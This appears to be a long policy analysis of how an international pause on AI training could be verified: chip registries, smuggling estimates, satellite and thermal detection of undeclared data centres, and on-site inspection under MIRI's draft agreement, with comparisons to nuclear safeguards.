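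About 950 H100s can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, within a month. That is 0.005 per cent of the stock of AI chips. Estimates based on sales figures will never be that precise, and the same percentage error covers more chips each year as the stock grows.

An error in a total does not mean that somebody is hiding chips, and chips scattered among hundreds of owners do not form a cluster. Unlike an estimate, a registry would account for chips one by one and could show which were missing. But by the same arithmetic, it would have to be almost complete to rule out a forbidden run by counting alone.

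### Chips sold before the registry

Chips that were already in use when the registry began are the hardest to register completely, because a record that starts at the factory doesn't include them. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024, and the group thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Scher and Thiergart would locate existing chips through owners' declarations and physical inspections, then monitor them with cameras or location reporting. The five large American companies could presumably produce inventories fairly quickly. Chips that passed through several resellers, or whose first buyer has closed, would be much harder to trace. Customs and sales records could help, but only if the chips' sellers kept good records.

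Rahman points out that newer methods of distributed training can combine different types of hardware, so old unregistered chips could be added to registered ones to push a run over the limit without the regulator knowing. But because distributed training is less efficient, a registry that covered most of the existing stock could still leave a violator without enough hardware.

Chips from before the registry would become a smaller share of the world's stock over time, but their number would fall only as they broke down. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, they would make up less than 40 per cent of it after one year and about 15 per cent after two. However, a training run depends on how many chips somebody has, so this falling share would help less than one might expect.

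### Estimates of smuggling

American export controls are the closest test so far of whether a government can keep track of AI chips, and the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's AI computing power.

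Epoch AI reached this figure by two routes. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s were diverted or disappeared in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowers this number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for this share, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

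Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports say that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A registry's operators would have to explain a gap like this, but the missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

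The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, which is consistent with the 70 to 100 that reporters found. Each seller might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate combines the results of both methods, with more weight on the documented cases.

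Much of the second method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. The table compares the published estimates, in H100-equivalents with 90 per cent ranges.

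| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but both later ones build on CNAS's work, so their agreement confirms less than it might seem to. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

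### Nvidia's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged smuggling for the first time on 3 December 2026 before the Senate Banking Committee, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" with Nvidia chips inside, he told the committee's chairman, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

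Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a global supply chain with many tiers, according to *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia denies knowingly diverting its technology. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments.

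What Nvidia knew remains in dispute. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government had told the company. Whatever the company knew, even a manufacturer that sends staff to count its customers' chips can lose track of them. Nvidia has no general power to enter a customer's building, and a registry would need inspectors with that power.

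### What existing records hold

Governments already have some of the information that a registry would collect. Export licences record restricted sales, and customs data track hardware that crosses borders. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need. They would also ask banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware.

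One proposed model for checks on individual buyers is Blue Lantern, an American programme for exports of defence equipment. Officials can check a proposed sale before they grant the licence, before the goods leave, and after delivery. A similar programme for AI chips would catch some false buyers but leave large gaps. Export records do not cover chips that an American company buys and installs in the United States, and a check after delivery shows only where the chips were on that day.

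### What a registry would reveal

A full registry would expose much more than these records do. Chip companies do not consistently publish their exact sales, and an entry for every chip would show how much computing power each company had, where it was and how quickly it was growing. Competitors would find this very useful. States would have to disclose their national totals and perhaps the sites where their armed forces or intelligence agencies keep AI chips, which is likely to be the harder concession.

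Several proposals try to limit how much information is exposed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only certain chips, or only large quantities, where less individual privacy is at stake. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that allied states share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs. States would accept sharing totals more easily, but a verifier who saw only totals could not match individual chips with their registry entries.

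Even a complete registry of chips' owners and locations would not show who was using them or what they were training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so those chips would be registered to companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Users may also be in a different country from the chips. Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Current export controls generally permit such remote use, with some restrictions on the user and the purpose, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude it.

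## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

A registry covers only chips that somebody has reported. To find the others, a verifier has to look for the buildings that house them, usually without the owner's help. In arms control, governments check compliance with "national technical means", methods that need no permission from the country under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues apply the term to AI and count satellites, electricity data, customs and bank records, and whistleblowers among these methods.

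In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for undeclared data centres to become unworkable before any other part of enforcing a compute limit. As training methods improve, a forbidden run needs fewer chips and fits into a smaller site. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so the verifier has many more buildings to check. The verifier's other tasks, tracking new chips and controlling the ones it already monitors, depend much less on the size of a site.

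### Satellite images

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, backup generators along its sides, and a nearby substation that connects it to the grid. A warehouse may have the same broad, pale roof, but it has lorries and loading bays along its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

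Outsiders can follow construction at the largest sites almost stage by stage. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Builders began clearing land in February 2025, and by September the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, was 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June 2026. These estimates are consistent with a company filing that gave chip numbers and power for the first stages.

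Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data centre in September 2026, at 946 megawatts. By early November, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 has since regained the lead with 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

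Images can also contradict an owner's account. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that earlier that month, builders had not finished the foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site, where the company had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

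The method works in China too, though with fewer supporting documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, where analysts inferred that buildings were in use from parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and the coloured traces that spinning fans leave in satellite images. They also found that two of the three zones, but not the third, had the amount of cooling typical of AI work. This suggests that cooling is at least a clue to a data centre's use, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that visual images can distinguish AI data centres from others.

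### Coverage and errors

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub is the best public test of how much outsiders can find. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced it in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026, the hub covered 44 per cent of the world's AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the figure was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

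These figures are weak evidence of how well the method would find a hidden site. Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, and uses images mainly to locate and measure the sites. Its analysts do sometimes find a site by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. But they already knew which county to search and what to look for. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large data centres can look too generic to identify. A government with its own satellites and informants could presumably do better than a small research group, but nobody has published a test of this.

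When the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment in two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads for servers and other IT equipment)

The first step can be quite accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Where they could compare the model with another estimate, its result was between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. They had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent test would be. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

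Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some data centres have no obvious outdoor cooling, so the model does not cover them.

The second step is less certain, since nobody can see the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its estimate of computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, because its analysts had revised their view of which chips were inside. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Who owns the chips can be equally unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221-megawatt site in Inner Mongolia whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

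### How large a site has to be

The table gives published power estimates for sites of different sizes. Most are from Epoch AI, whose *Colossus 1* gives the figure for the older Memphis site. The last row uses Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion of about one megawatt per thousand H100s. The final column shows how long each site would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold in MIRI's draft agreement, if all its chips worked together at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

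| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 28 minutes |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 51 minutes |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 MW | 276,000 | 2.5 hours |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 6 hours |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 9 hours |
| Meta Aiken | 129 MW | 147,000 | 5 hours |
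| A site with 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 10,000 | 3 days |

The sites at the top of the table need cooling and power equipment on the scale of a city's, so nobody could plausibly build them without outsiders noticing. Sources disagree about the size below which detection becomes unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method mostly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones.

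Even the lowest of these figures is high for a strict pause. The roughly 950 H100s that could reach the Strict Threshold within a month would need only about 1 megawatt, as much as many factories and hospitals use. A cluster at the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap near the scale of today's largest training runs, but they could not enforce the draft's limits.

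### Heat and electricity

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because this heat is difficult to mask, even when the building is out of sight. Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. They think governments could have this method ready in less than a year.

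Commercial thermal images are now sharp enough to show separate buildings. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises investors proof that a site has started running, often days or weeks before any public announcement. This is a vendor's claim about sites its customers already know about. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company wants to monitor steel and cement works in the same way, which indicates that many other places give off strong, steady heat. Cryptocurrency mines are even harder to distinguish from data centres, since they too are buildings full of processors that run day and night.

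Electricity records could show how much power reaches a site. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could get this data from measuring devices on the grid or through espionage, then estimate the number of operations from the energy used. Economists have similarly compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimating operations this way is imprecise and may reveal only large violations.

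The table shows one reason for this. Meta's site at Aiken needs less power than Huawei's at Horinger but has almost twice the computing capacity, because its chips are more efficient. A site's capacity also differs from its consumption. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average. And a meter at the fence shows only that something inside is using electricity, whatever the machines are doing. (Finer measurements inside a declared data centre may reveal more about the type of work.)

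Power companies and local authorities also publish useful documents. In Memphis, the city's utility released a satellite image marking two substations for Colossus 1, of 8 and 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists spotted a third substation about the size of the larger one and inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's later plans. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their generators, and the application may list every generator. Such records are easiest to get where local government is open, so they help least in the countries that a rival would most want to check.

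### Customs and financial records

Trade and bank records reveal purchases, so they can help find a data centre even if the building looks ordinary. Their usefulness depends on how much somebody buys and from whom. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre has a capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which implies $380 million for a 10-megawatt site and $38 million for a 1-megawatt site. A bank would notice either amount, but it would have more trouble telling whether the buyer was a university, a cloud company or a front for someone else.

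Wasil and colleagues propose that governments compare alerts from banks with customs data. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crime unit. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

Sales and company records identify the owners of many of the world's chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have an identified corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in the Chinese total and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, enough for many hidden sites. Identifying a chip's owner also does not reveal where the chip is.

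Documents can also show who is involved in a building programme. Strider (2025), an intelligence company, identified 856 organisations involved in China's construction of AI data centres. At least 88 had documented ties to the Chinese armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. The same report cites a Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. A verifier could use a list of such sites to decide where to point a satellite, but the list may include projects that are never built and would omit any kept secret.

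### People with inside knowledge

Insiders can report details that satellite images don't show. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the project described the chip model and number, and said the chips were for inference, with no current plans for training. A satellite would have shown, at most, a building and how much cooling it had. But the plan depended on Huawei's production, and an owner can change what chips are used for after installing them.

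Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to their six layers of verification, three of which rely on people. Their whistleblower programmes would be narrow, so that staff could report a violation without exposing a company's other secrets.

Wasil and colleagues would accept reports from employees, contractors and local residents. Whistleblowers would need secure and anonymous channels, legal support and job protection. Since they might have to flee or report to a foreign body, countries would also have to cooperate to protect them. Wasil and colleagues favour paying for verified information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement in 2016.

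That example comes from a country whose government wanted to catch the offender. Under an international pause, the offender may be the government itself, and job protection in national law would then help very little. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state could stop employees from contacting the verifier. They propose regular in-person interviews, an idea they credit to Baker, so that staff would not have to make contact on their own. But the state has to agree to the interviews, so this method is only partly a way of detecting data centres from outside.

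Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might help the interviewers, but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can work without anyone's consent, but other countries can't easily check their findings, and an accusation based on a secret source may persuade nobody outside the government that makes it.

Informants can report a site of any size, but fewer people know about a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect human sources, like visual signs, to become scarcer as sites shrink. Rahman's simulation of distributed training suggests the opposite for a violator with many small sites, because each site adds staff who might talk.

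### Proving that nothing is hidden

Finding a hidden data centre proves a violation, but a search that finds nothing should reassure a government only to the extent that it was likely to find a site if one existed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret site. If its search would find such a site 80 per cent of the time and turns up nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the search would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 17 per cent. A search for a site the size of Colossus 2 is more like the first case, and a search for a thousand chips in an ordinary building is more like the second.

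Satellite images can also make a harmless site look suspicious. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like a nuclear reactor under construction but turned out to be a hotel. Nuclear inspectors therefore use satellite images mostly to prepare and direct other work. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) describe the images as a reference for planning inspections and noticing changes at nuclear sites.

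*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the talks about a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared from the other side's inspectors, rather than a scientist's calculation. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty the countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

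Daley considers an AI agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it. He argues that attempts to reduce the remaining doubt can undermine one another. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more access. Better AI analysis makes violations easier to detect, but it also makes other secrets easier to extract from the same data, so it doesn't resolve the problem.

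One option, as in 1963, is to limit only what outsiders can detect. For example, the two sides could cap the largest data centres, which each could watch from space. But such a cap would permit training far above the draft agreement's threshold, and it would have to rely on the size of sites while the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful. They argue that if the verifier can track every new chip from the factory, no more chips can reach hidden sites, and it has to search only for those already unaccounted for when the agreement began. Those chips would age and break down, and the verifier could keep looking for them for years. This argument depends on nearly complete tracking, and the record on smuggling gives little reason to expect that soon.

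Governments would also have to decide what to do about a suspicious site they cannot identify from outside. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can ask for access and other states can presume a violation if a government refuses. An AI agreement could make refusal a breach, so the verifier would not have to prove what was inside the building.

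## Inspecting declared data centres

Once a country has declared a data centre, the verifier can go inside to check its contents rather than estimate them from external features such as cooling towers. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and five include tamper-proof cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls inspection the most straightforward way to verify an agreement and rates it as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits leave gaps.

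It is much harder for inspectors to tell what running chips are doing than to confirm that chips are in the building or switched off. How well they can do this largely determines whether a pause could begin now or would first need years of engineering.

### From declaration to return visit

Under MIRI's draft agreement, each country has 120 days to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The country must update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, to keep the number of sites low enough to monitor.

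A declaration could also cover the building itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, compares nuclear plants with their declared designs. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks to make sure nobody builds a data centre with hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Once inside, they would compare the chips with the register. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample. If each chip took a minute, one inspector would need almost seven working years to check every chip at a site with 800,000. Checking about 2,500 chips would take roughly a week and give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 950 were missing, enough to reach the draft's Strict Threshold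 within a month.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that, on the same visit, inspectors could also confirm that the site uses only approved chip models, that its total computing speed is below any agreed limit, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Inspectors could also read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. The draft's register includes the links between chips, so they could check the cabling against it. Power readings would show whether the site's consumption fits the declared equipment.

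Before leaving, inspectors can put seals on equipment and install cameras. The IAEA's seals each carry a unique identifier and show whether somebody has opened or moved a container, and a seal on a server could do the same. Baker and colleagues propose cameras that reveal tampering and that inspectors check in person. Neither seals nor cameras physically stop anyone from removing a chip, so both work only if somebody notices and responds.

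After the first visit, the draft also requires a country to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction.

How often inspectors should return depends on how quickly a violation could happen. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, or about one every 20 days. That works for counting missiles, which take a long time to build. But the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle could reach the Strict Threshold in less than an hour if all its chips worked together. Return visits can show that chips are still in place, but a forbidden run could start and finish between visits. At large sites, the verifier therefore needs either permanent inspectors or equipment that keeps a reliable record between visits.

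*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on remote monitoring equipment. To protect trade secrets, it would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the equipment. This is much less intrusive than the MIRI draft, but it assumes that the remote monitoring already works.

### What inspectors can confirm

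Inspectors may be able to confirm that chips stay in a building without entering it. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles and sometimes x-ray them, but they could not go into the factory. Chips are far smaller than missiles, so guards at a data centre would have to search much more than large trucks.

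It is also fairly easy to verify that chips are switched off. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from 2025, points out that a large data centre with its chips running uses a huge amount of power and cooling. A thousand H100s would account for only a tenth of a per cent of New Carlisle's full load, but they would be conspicuous if everything else were off. The power draw of sixteen could still be hard to distinguish from that of lighting and security equipment, so inspectors would also have to look at the machines.

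A person standing beside running chips can learn almost nothing about what they are computing, because the fans and lights look much the same in training as in inference. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept some form of activity log. The verifier would then need to check whether the logs were true, for example by repeating some of the recorded work or comparing the logs with data from devices on the cables.

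Those tools were still at an early stage in mid-2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot system the firm built that records network traffic and repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the results, including the failures. These experiments are useful, but a rack is a very small part of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

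### Inspection without new tools

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that existing tools are enough to sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better ones. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies and data centres. They could question staff, examine hardware and read, but not alter, the companies' messages, code and computing records. According to the article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of the jobs they run. Inspectors could use AI agents to search all this material.

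The proposal's main strength is that a cheat would have to falsify many things consistently. A secret training run would need code, data and staff, and the cheat would have to remove its computing time from the records. In an ordinary company, somebody would probably notice. But the inspectors would still depend on records that the prover controls, and Wasil and colleagues list false logs among the ways to defeat an inspection. A state that organised the deception could also use a site outside the companies under inspection.

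AI Frontiers compares inspecting data centres to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. Those inspections are evidence that rivals can tolerate inspectors. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could verify a training limit, because counting warheads is much more like counting chips than like finding out what the chips compute.

The 2025 research note suggests a simpler arrangement for sites that only run existing models. The two countries would put their chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each chip to run a model both sides had approved. Each side would then know what software was on the chips at the start. This avoids having to work out afterwards what a private data centre had been doing, but the countries would have to move their chips, and customers would have to run their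 work on jointly controlled machines.

### Article VII of the draft agreement

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, countries accept continuous on-site verification of how their declared clusters use their chips. The technical body would choose the methods and update them. The article suggests six:

- inspectors in person
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network activity
- mechanisms on the chips, including ones that engineers add later and ones that let the coalition's Executive Council disable chips remotely
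- the operator's declarations of the work its chips do
- repeating declared work to check that those declarations are accurate

The technical body could also restrict how chips operate, for example by slowing the links between them so that training becomes impractical. If the body decides that the available methods still cannot give enough assurance at a site, the operator must switch off the AI hardware. Inspectors or other approved methods would then continually confirm that the hardware stayed off.

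This means the owner of the chips bears the consequences of any uncertainty. The verifier does not have to prove that a violation took place, and an operator who wants to keep a data centre running has a strong reason to help make verification work. Scher and colleagues see continued use of chips as an incentive to join. They note that governments already make some businesses accept permanent inspection, and that American meat producers, for example, cannot slaughter animals unless inspectors are present.

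For the medium-sized training runs that need approval, another article requires both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to agree in writing before training starts. Either side can refuse. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away.

Article VII allows sites to be treated differently. A data centre that once trained leading models might need especially close monitoring, while military or intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect this flexibility to make the agreement more acceptable, but warn that countries might see it as unfair. Fewer visits would also reduce foreign inspectors' access to some of the sites a rival is most likely to suspect.

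### The cost of idle data centres

Scher and colleagues do not yet trust remote monitoring, so they think that until better tools exist, chips will probably have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. If the people on site could not tell permitted work from forbidden training, Article VII would require the chips to be switched off, so a pause agreed today could leave data centres idle.

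It is uncertain how long the chips would stay idle. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips with suitable security would take two to five years to develop, and as of late 2025 they had seen no significant progress since then. The new chips would also have to replace old ones, although Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the coalition was already tracking them. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a long wait could use up much of their working life.

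There seems to be no published estimate of what this would cost, but known prices give a rough idea. If the equipment at New Carlisle, a $35 billion site, were useful for five years, an idle year would waste about $7 billion, minus the savings on electricity. For the world's whole stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, priced like H100s, the figure would be about $125 billion a year. These amounts cover only the hardware, not the AI services that people and businesses would lose, which might be worth considerably more.

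American companies own most of the hardware and would bear most of the direct cost, which could make the United States less willing to agree to a pause, even if its government wanted one. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility at a single point. They think the main benefit of better tools is to let permitted work continue, which would make an agreement easier to accept. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise argues that research now could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements.

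A government that thought the danger was immediate might still accept leaving chips idle. Inspectors could verify a shutdown with much simpler equipment, and the coalition could let sites reopen one by one as methods improved. A pause could therefore be verified before better tools exist, though it would probably be expensive at first.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The IAEA shows that an international body can monitor sensitive sites on a large scale. It runs about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The agency compares what countries report with its own measurements and with public information, so a false declaration has to pass several independent checks.

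*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and looks for counterparts in AI. It discusses three in detail and rates how feasible each would be.

| IAEA tool | Use in nuclear safeguards | Proposed AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects public information about nuclear activities | A public database of AI news, research and hardware shipments | High |
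| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets countries report more than the rules require | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as their use of compute | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Itemises all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low |

The inventory matters most for inspecting a data centre, yet it has the lowest rating, for political reasons. Listing chips, memory and network equipment is not especially difficult, but no international body has the power to demand such a list. An agreement like MIRI's would create a body with that power, so the low rating reflects what could happen soon more than what inspectors could do under a treaty.

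The comparison is less useful for checking what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing or has changed, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before, and its seal may be intact. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Under a compute cap, inspectors don't have to judge what a model is for, but they still have to find out how much training took place.

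Inspection methods would also need frequent revision. The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change substantially within 6 to 24 months. The IAEA averages only a little over two activities a year per facility, far too few to catch a training run that takes hours or days. Its cameras and sensors, which run continuously, are a closer model, although a camera would show only that nobody had touched a server.

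Challenge inspections have a different weakness, which is that they depend on one country accusing another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects a violation can have the site inspected at short notice, and the MIRI draft includes a similar right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that countries have not used this right when a great power protected the violator. They recommend that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. In a pause led by the United States and China, the suspected violator might itself be a great power, so accusing it would be even riskier.

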